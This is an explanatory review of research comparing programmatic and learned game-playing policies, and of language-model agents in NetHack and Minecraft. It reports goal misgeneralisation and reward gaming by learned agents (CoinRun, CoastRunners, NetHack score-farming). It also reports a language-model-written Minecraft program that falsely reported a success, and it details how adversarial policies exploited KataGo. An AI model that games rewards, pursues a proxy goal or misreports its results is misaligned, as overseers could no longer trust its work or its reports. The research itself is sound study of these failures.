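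The state machines did better on another measure. Two of the 30 solved all 100 of the narrow test cases. None of the 15 networks did, although six had solved all 100 training cases. A designer who can train many policies and keep the best might therefore prefer the state machines, but two successes are weak evidence.

Rajabpour and colleagues then built a task meant to favour programs. In a normal KAREL maze, the agent always has a wall beside it to follow. Their SPARSEMAZE has corridors two squares wide, so an agent with local perceptions needs to remember where it has been. Networks with memory, trained on 20-by-20 mazes, scored an average of 0.09 on mazes of that size, where 1 means reaching the goal. On 100-by-100 mazes the score was 0.11.

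The program came from FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that lists the squares one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program scored 1.00 at both maze sizes, and it will work on a maze of any size because nothing in it depends on the dimensions.

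This comparison is much less fair than the one in KAREL. Breadth-first search moves from one square on its list to another that may be on the far side of the maze, and Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the agent can jump around. The program they print avoids jumping because it reads the complete wall map and the goal's position, then plans a path before it starts to walk. The networks seem to have perceived only their local surroundings. The language model's training text also very probably included breadth-first search many times, while the networks had to learn everything from a reward for reaching the goal. The result comes from a single run of FunSearch. It shows that a program can express an exact method that works at every size, but it doesn't show that a network with the same map would have failed.

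### What the form of the policy contributes

The observation was an important cause of the gap in KAREL, as was the reward in TORCS. Rajabpour and colleagues also suspect that networks generalised worse because training optimised them more thoroughly. On this view, the 2018 driving programs transferred partly because the search was too weak to find a program that exploited every straight on the training track. They predict that better-optimised programs would crash on new tracks too, but they did not test this. Their explanation would fit Pan and colleagues' results with faulty rewards, since the reward on one track is only a proxy for driving well on any track.

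*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the team's 2026 version of the study, describes two ways the form of the policy can still matter ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training situations). The form has to be able to express a policy that generalises, and the training or search has to be able to find that policy. For instance, a decision tree without memory can't repeat a sequence of moves, but adding the last action to its input can make this possible. The paper concludes that the programming languages in the earlier studies could express much the same policies as networks, and that the changes to reward and observation helped training find the good ones.

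Finding a good program remains hard. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) notes that most early work used programs without memory, such as decision trees, and that programs with loops can be harder to learn. Some methods speed up the search by blending all the candidate branches into a mixture, which an algorithm can adjust gradually as it would a network's weights. But *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) reports that performance drops significantly when these methods convert the mixture back into an ordinary program, because the conversion can discard useful branches.

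Networks have also become better at transfer in racing. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) describes a single trained policy that drives 100 unfamiliar vehicles in Gran Turismo 7. It gets no description of the car and has to adapt from its recent experience. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks can't generalise, but it doesn't show that they generalise better than programs, because nobody has tested a program on the same task.

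### Proving that a policy works

Generalisation is only one reason to want a program. People can also read a program, repair it and sometimes prove things about it. They can't read or repair a network's weights in a comparable way. Trivedi and colleagues asked people without special expertise to improve LEAPS programs on three tasks where the programs did poorly. Three edits raised the average reward by 97%, and five edits raised it by 125%.

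The best-known work on proof is *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018). Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a network. Like the TORCS search, it repeatedly lets the imitator play and records what the network would have done. It also gives each state s a weight,

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the state's value and the value of the worst action there. In the game Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, the choice of action hardly matters while the ball is far away, so the weight is close to 0. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a mistake costs a point and the weight is large. The tree therefore spends its branches on the moments that matter. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the Atari version of Pong perfectly, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

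Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. They needed to show only that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it is back there within 40 steps, because then it can never get past the paddle, however long the game lasts. A tree's decisions are simple comparisons, so a logic solver can check the claim for all the infinitely many starting positions at once.

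The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbled and could miss the ball. The researchers added one node to the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. A slightly longer paddle also fixed the problem. The original network didn't make this mistake, but nobody could say whether it made others.

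Proof still requires specifying the right property. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both the network and the tree earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable, meaning that it would settle back to the upright position. The reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues had to imitate a different controller to get a stable tree. Verma and colleagues proved that their driving program's acceleration always stays between about −55 and 53, but this was of little use because the simulator cuts off extreme values anyway.

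VIPER's proofs also depend on conditions that many games don't meet. The tree needs meaningful inputs, such as the ball's position and speed, which in Atari Pong someone must first extract from the screen. A proof about winning needs an exact model of the game. The researchers didn't have one for Atari Pong, so they could check only how much an input could change before the tree chose a different action. The proof for the pole covered just ten time steps and used an approximation of the physics.

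Large trees are also hard to read. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes. A computer can trace any decision through such a tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can't work through the calculation unaided. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't balance size and performance as well as possible. But *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which applies programmatic policies to scheduling, notes that deeper programs can perform better and are harder to understand, so its experiments limit the depth to four.

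Researchers don't agree on how to measure readability. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) turned expert networks into several kinds of small program and found that no kind gave the best trade-off between readability and performance on every task.

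## Do learned agents hold up against new levels, opponents and partners?

The tests of programs and networks changed only the level, for example by enlarging a maze or sharpening the corners of a race track, and the agents that failed mostly crashed or got lost. An agent can also fail on a new level by moving skilfully towards the wrong place. In games with several players, an opponent may play in a way that never came up in training, or a partner may give signals that the agent misinterprets.

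### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game where a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A program can generate as many levels as needed.

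In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because it may lie in the agent's path, so a success rate can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

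The reward was correct throughout, with 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level, so an agent could earn the same reward by learning to move right as by learning to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to tend to learn the easier goal in such cases, and an agent can move right without recognising a coin. A shaping bonus for approaching the coin would not have helped, because on those levels it would also have rewarded moving right.

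Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and more variation improved them further. This effect comes from a tiny difference in reward. Suppose an agent always survives, always runs right and touches 55% of the randomly placed coins. With 2% of levels varied, it earns an average of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91 per level, while an agent that always fetches the coin earns 10. With no varied levels, both earn 10, so more training can't distinguish them by reward.

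The variation doesn't have to cover every case. In DeepMind's version of the experiment, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the training coins were all in the last 20% of the level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. An agent in a maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in the top-right corner, then spread the cheese over a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

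An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal as if it were the goal itself. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests, not for collecting keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

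It is hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. PPO, the training algorithm, produces a value estimate along with the policy, and this estimate was highest next to the wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The estimate and the policy had learned different wrong goals, so anyone who inspected only the estimate would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

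### Wrong goal, wrong reward or no skill

In Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

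The first is the probability that an agent pursuing a reward R would take the path, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The second is the probability of the same path under policies d that aren't optimising anything, called devices. The weights η give the prior plausibility of each reward or device. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low but the first probability is, on average, larger than the second.

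They checked the definition in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy still walked to the goal's training position after the goal had moved. Another had memorised a single route and acted randomly when it started somewhere else. The calculation gave a probability above 99% that the first policy was pursuing a goal, and 7% for the second. This calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger games, so for CoinRun the diagnosis rests on watching the agent.

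The CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon scored very well on the reward its designers had written, so the reward was at fault. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly on its own training reward once the coin moved. An agent that runs into the first monster also scores badly, but it doesn't reach any other goal either. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do much more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

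The CoinRun experiments included no hand-written agent, so any comparison with rules there is untested. A programmer who had seen only the usual levels might well write "move right and jump over obstacles", which would fail in the same way as the learned agent. However, anyone reading that rule could notice that it leaves out the coin. A better rule, "go to the coin", would need code to find the coin in the picture and plan a path to it. Such code might fail sooner than a network, at the first unfamiliar obstacle, but the programmer could trace the failure to a missing case.

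*CoinRun* describes another possible remedy for a learned agent besides varied levels, a method called ACE. It continued to learn on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. The paper reports that the resulting agent pursued the coin.

### An opponent trained to find the weak spot

KataGo, the Go program that learned by self-play with some hand-made Go features, is far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary could only play legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies when choosing them. It started from random weights, practised against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

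The adversary first learned to exploit KataGo's passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo's scoring rules give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

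A hand-written rule closed this gap, which was simple enough to state in one sentence. The rule let KataGo pass only when all its legal moves were inside territory that was safe even if it never played there again. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo stayed about as strong as before.

The team then trained a new adversary against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then encircles the ring and captures it all at once, although KataGo has many chances to save it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

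More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

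Even amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but the adversary beats KataGo. Training against copies of itself made KataGo strong enough to beat professionals but left it with blind spots, probably because copies with the same blind spot never attack it.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other top programs. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs.

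### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The second was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its main developer had suggested that it might never learn to follow a large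 ring all the way round. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
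| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defences failed against newly trained attackers, but the attacks became harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

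The transformer's losses rule out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, although the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally. The networks learned narrowly in the nine-round loop. Each version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had practised on, but an adversary could beat it again with a slightly different ring. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle.

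In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule makes illegal. So including this information in the input didn't ensure that the network used it when it mattered.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But in their loop of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program adapt while it is being attacked.

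As of December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cites the original attack as a demonstration that agents trained in multi-player games are vulnerable. It also presents MADRID, which finds such weaknesses with less computation by searching directly for situations in which a policy plays badly, instead of training an adversary. KataGo has continued to change, with a new release in August 2026, so the win rates from the 2024 experiments may not apply to the current program. But the defences tested in those experiments give little reason to assume that the weakness is gone.

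The Go studies tested attacks only on learned programs. The closest result for rule-based agents comes from microRTS, where Leenders and colleagues' agent learned to beat the bot TMA by practising against it. This result doesn't show whether scripts are easier to exploit than networks.

The claim that people could find a script's gaps by reading it also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Chinook's programmers could read every line of their evaluation function and still missed serious errors for years. Reading a network is much harder, though. The team that discovered the ring attack found a few internal signals in KataGo that differed sharply between a ring and a nearly identical position without one, but these signals did not explain the mistake. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before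 a trained adversary did.

### Partners who speak a different code

In the card game Hanabi, players work as a team to play cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, and they may communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as "these two cards are red". Good teams therefore use conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning.

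Self-play produces such conventions, but they can be arbitrary. Suppose a hint about red comes to mean "play your newest card" in one training run and "discard your oldest card" in another. Each code works when an agent plays with a copy of itself. But if the agent from the second run hints red to make the agent from the first discard a card, its partner will play one instead. Training gave neither agent an incentive to use a code that outsiders would understand, because neither ever played with outsiders.

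*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), collected published scores for many agents, including these:

| Agent | Type | With a copy of itself | With other AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | Learned | 22.7 | 1.0 | |
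| SAD | Learned | 24.0 | 3.0 | |
| SAD with an extra training target | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Piers | Rule-based | 17.3 | 11.2 | |
| Intentional AI | Rule-based | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The scores come from different studies with different partners, so small differences mean little. But a high score with copies of itself doesn't guarantee that an agent will score well with other partners, and an agent that plays well with other programs may still play badly with people. Intentional AI has the lowest score of these agents when it plays with itself, yet it scored about as well with people as Other-Play did. Its rules are based on how people normally interpret what others tell them.

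Other-Play was designed to avoid private codes. During training, it shuffles the names of the colours between the partners, so a convention that gives red a special meaning stops working. Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer Other-Play to SmartBot, the rule-based agent with the best self-play score, and to score higher with it.

Twenty-nine adults, most of them experienced players, each played three games with one agent and three with the other. They were not told which agent was which, and the order varied between participants. The agent made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it the better player. Of the eight direct comparisons in the final survey, only the one about mental effort showed no significant preference.

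Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play, while novices rated the agents about equally. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". People reported low mental effort with Other-Play partly because some of them had given up on working with it.

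The study had 29 participants and could have missed a moderate difference in scores, so it doesn't show that the agents were equally good. It also tested only one agent of each type, so people's dislike of Other-Play may not extend to learned agents in general. People may have disliked it because Other-Play trains agents for partners who have prepared in the same way, which human players haven't. Its shuffling also doesn't remove every private code. Some versions use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, which a newcomer could work out only by watching many games.

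### Training for unfamiliar partners

Practising with rule-based partners can teach a learned agent more human conventions. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained agents with partners whose rules drew on human play. Most of these partners produced agents that played well only with partners they had trained with, but one led to a much more general policy. Researchers still use this kind of training. In a study for *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops questionnaires about teamwork, 94 people played with another person, with the rule-based agent Piers, and with a learned agent that had practised with Piers.

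Agents can also practise with a model of human decisions, since few laboratories can arrange millions of games with real people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) proposes this for Hanabi. It notes that pairs of people on one website averaged 17 points, while the best rule-based agents averaged 15 when playing with people, which left room for improvement.

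Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, returned to the question with 241 participants and more agents. They also measured how the agents fared with unfamiliar AI partners, which allows a direct comparison between rules and learning:

| Agent | Type | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Rule-based | 23.3 | 10.4 |
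| HolmesBot | Rule-based | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 23.9 | 16.4 |

The rule-based agents coped worse here. SmartBot's rules also rely on conventions, and it plays badly with a partner that doesn't follow them. A programmer can look up what a SmartBot hint means and either change the rule or explain it to a partner. That is a reasonable argument for rules, but these experiments didn't test it, because the participants didn't have SmartBot's code.

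The larger study also tested agents trained by *off-belief learning*, a newer method that trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had no private conventions, so a hint means little more than what it literally states. Participants rated these agents above the rule-based ones, so people in 2021 probably preferred SmartBot because Other-Play's behaviour puzzled them rather than because they disliked learned agents in general. How well an agent played with other AI partners predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did.

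## What changed when learned models began to write the rules and the rewards?

A programmer wrote SmartBot's Hanabi rules, while Other-Play's conventions came from training. By 2026, several teams had tried using a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text and program code, to write the program that plays. Such programs are harder to classify because anyone can read their rules, much as they could read SmartBot's, but a neural network wrote them. A language model wrote the program that solved SPARSEMAZE.

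### Learning which moves are legal

Language models can be bad at following the rules of a game. In a chess competition on Kaggle, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. People usually prevent illegal moves by writing a *harness*, the code around a language model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and stores its notes. Each new game needs a new harness. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own harness.

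The harness has two main functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. They improve in a loop:

1. The current code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, and stops if it makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. The system collects up to five of the failures, with their error messages.
3. The model reads the code, a description of the game and the failures, then writes a new version.
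4. The system stores that version with its share of legal moves, and picks a version to revise next.

If the checker approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions, but if the checker correctly rejected the move, the model revises only the proposing function. To pick the next version, the system uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of each version's quality, based on its record so far, and takes the highest. The system usually picks versions with good records but occasionally tries a less proven one.

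Lou and colleagues ran this loop on 145 text games, after deleting any lists of available moves from the games' messages. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess. In fresh tests, the code then made only legal moves in all 145 games.

During play, the model suggests a move and the checker sends it back if it is illegal. With the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. A few illegal moves still got through in seven of 16 one-player games, and the highest rate was 3.4% of moves, in the fifteen puzzle. This was possibly because the model suggested kinds of move that the tests had never produced.

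### Leaving the model out of the game

Lou and colleagues then had the model write the whole policy, so that no language model was needed during play. Their search gave each program a score H:

$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it makes an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the game's own reward, between 0 and 1, given only at the end of the game. A program that plays legally and achieves nothing still scores 0.5, so the search gets useful feedback before any program wins. This is a shaped reward written by people, although it guides a search over programs instead of a learning network.

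After an average of 89 rounds per game, the programs had an average H of 0.939, which corresponds to a game reward of about 0.88 if every move was legal. In the final evaluation on 16 one-player games, they averaged 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
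| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Each of the other eight | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The programs' lead depends on Peg Jump, where 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were illegal. Without that game, the averages are 0.861 for the programs and 0.872 for GPT-5.2. Since GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times, it is safer to call the two about equal. The programs have a much clearer advantage in running cost, which was almost nothing, compared with about $640 to test GPT-5.2 at two effort settings. Writing the programs took many calls to a model, but this had to be done only once per game.

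The Minesweeper program is an example of such a policy. Each number on the board is the count of mines in the squares around it. Suppose one number has one mine left to locate, in square a or b, and a neighbouring number has one left among a, b and c. The mine must be in a or b, so c is safe, and the program has a rule for this case. When no square is certain, it estimates the risk from nearby numbers. For squares with no number nearby, it assumes that the board has ten mines, described in a code comment as "a common setup". Anyone reading that line can tell that these estimates will be off on a board with 20 mines, whereas a similar assumption in a network's weights would be very hard to find.

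Lou and colleagues did not try having the model write whole policies for two-player games. They thought a good policy would often have to search through the opponent's replies, and for that the model would also need to write an accurate simulator of the game.

### Programs that answer programs

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, did write programs for two-player games. Their starting point was an existing method that keeps a growing set of policies. In each round it works out an equilibrium mixture σ of the policies so far, then looks for a policy that does best against that mixture:

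$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma}\,[\,u(\pi, \pi')\,]$$

Here u(π, π′) is π's payoff when it plays against π′. The new policy, π\*, joins the set and the next round begins. Usually, π\* is a network trained by reinforcement learning. Hennes and colleagues instead gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules and either the opponents' source code or a summary of it, and had it write π\* as a program.

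In a 1,000-throw match of rock-paper-scissors, the process might start with a program that always plays rock. The best reply always plays paper, and the best reply to that always plays scissors. The equilibrium among these three programs is to pick one at random for each match. No fixed throw gains anything against this mixture, but a program that plays whatever beats the opponent's previous throw wins every throw after the first, whichever of the three it meets. The process therefore moves from programs that repeat one throw to programs that respond to the opponent's throws.

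The test opponents were 43 hand-written bots, mostly from old rock-paper-scissors competitions. Random play never wins or loses much, so a good entrant has to find patterns in the other bots without having patterns of its own. The table gives throws won minus throws lost.

| Player | Average result | Loss to its worst opponent | Average minus worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, revised after reading opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
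| Programs, revised after reading summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| Programs, not revised, after reading summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Programs from a large evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Language model that picks every throw itself | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning in the same framework | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Self-play learner that minimises regret | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

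Reading the code made more difference than revising did. With summaries in both cases, revision halved the worst loss but barely changed the last column, while the version that read the actual code scored much higher. Only opponents in readable form can offer this advantage. (The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.)

The programs beat the trained network by a wide margin, but that network was a weak opponent. The self-play learner in the last row used no language model and scored better overall than any of the programs. So this experiment is not good evidence that written programs beat learning in general.

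### A model that chooses among hand-written skills

People can also write the routines and let a language model decide when to use them. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in NetHack. They wrote 78 skills, such as exploring a level, fighting hand to hand and leaving a shop. Each is a short program that sends a series of ordinary commands and hands back control when it finishes or something unexpected happens. RAPH, the hybrid from the 2021 NetHack Challenge, had the opposite design, in which rules chose the skill and a network did the fighting.

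The researchers tested 14 language models with single commands only, with skills only, and with both. The same software tracked the map and inventory in all three cases.

| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Progression is an estimate, based on human games, that uses the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the hero reaches. Skills nearly tripled progression and cut the cost by 86%, because the model made only about a fifth as many decisions. This is the cleanest measurement of how much human-written routines help a language model. The agents still made very little progress, however, and Cupiał and colleagues point out that they did not come close to solving the game.

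Allowing both skills and single commands cost more than allowing skills alone, but it helped when the library lacked a needed skill. In one game, a guard found the hero in a vault and demanded that it leave its gold behind, but there was no skill for dropping gold. After several useless calls, GPT-5 dropped the gold with single commands, walked out and went back to using skills.

The researchers also trained two small models by reinforcement learning. The average gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times as large with skills as with single commands. Part of that advantage comes from measuring the training budget in model decisions. One skill can carry out many commands, so the agents with skills probably saw more of the game. But those agents also learned faster per hour of training.

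The reward was the change in the game's score, and training raised that score without taking the hero much closer to winning. After training with single commands, the two models scored 203 and 335 points, more than the 178 and 216 they had scored with skills before any training. Yet they reached only about level 1.5, a full level less than they had reached with skills. The extra points probably came from fights near the entrance.

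### One win at NetHack, and a search for many

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server. The game took 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny (2026) could determine in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent.

Astra built its own harness, although Kenny had believed in January that a language model would need a carefully handcrafted one to win. Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the harness's code. The harness presented the game as a terminal with some added structure and let Astra send several actions at once. It also used helper programs for tedious jobs and kept notes in files. Astra could also consult NetHack's source code, as AutoAscend's programmers had.

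One win in three attempts shows that such an agent can win, but three attempts are too few to estimate how often. The Valkyrie is also one of the strongest characters, whereas finalists in the 2021 challenge had to play the weak ones too.

Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) make this criticism too in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*. They work for Antithesis, which sells bug-finding software, and they call earlier wins by bots and AI narrow and dependent on luck. Their own system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack's *seeds*, the numbers that determine the dungeon and the dice rolls. Someone, often an AI agent, writes a partial description of how to play, and automatic search fills in the rest, much as the TORCS search filled in a sketch.

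The Antithesis result is a company's account of its own product. Finding a winning path is also a different task from playing one life. Suppose a game has 100 dangerous moments and a player has a 90% chance of surviving each one. A player with one life gets through them all about once in 38,000 games. A search that can retry each moment from its start needs about 111 tries in total. The Antithesis result is impressive as search, but Astra had to survive without going back.

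### Four agents in Minecraft

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a Google DeepMind model in a newly generated world with the single objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then it had written 2,783 programs, died 605 times and cost about $520 at list prices.

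The agents played by writing short programs, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron within 16 blocks. They didn't see the screen or press keys. A program typically ran for about half a minute and returned text with the results or an error, and then the agent wrote the next one. The programs controlled the game through Mineflayer, a library that people had written for Minecraft bots. Mineflayer can find a path or dig a block but contains no advice on how to win.

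The agents built up a stock of code as they went. Nineteen minutes in, one of them found a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and a function that works around it ended up in 655 programs by all four. They also replaced visual judgement with calculation. To find the portal to the dragon, a player throws an item called an Eye of Ender, which flies towards the nearest stronghold. One agent threw two from different places and recorded their paths. The first started at x = 17.5, z = −164.5, so after t blocks it would be at

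$$(17.5 + 0.324\,t,\;\; -164.5 - 0.946\,t)$$

The second throw gave a similar line. The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks along the first one, only 43 blocks from the portal room.

The dragon was much harder. It killed the agents 69 times, and the fight took nearly 14 hours, because they were slow to deal with ten crystals that kept healing it. One agent eventually found that they could reach the crystals by piling up dirt beside each pillar.

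The objective allowed any means within the rules and did not mention staying alive. All four agents once jumped into the void on purpose, because dying was the quickest way home and would reset a dragon that had got stuck. Human players use the same shortcut, so this is hardly specification gaming, but anyone who wanted the characters to survive would have had to include that in the objective.

Programs written by a language model also have ordinary bugs. One program reported a success that had not happened, and two minutes later the model wrote that the message came from "an unguarded script branch". Of the programs, 22% ended in an error.

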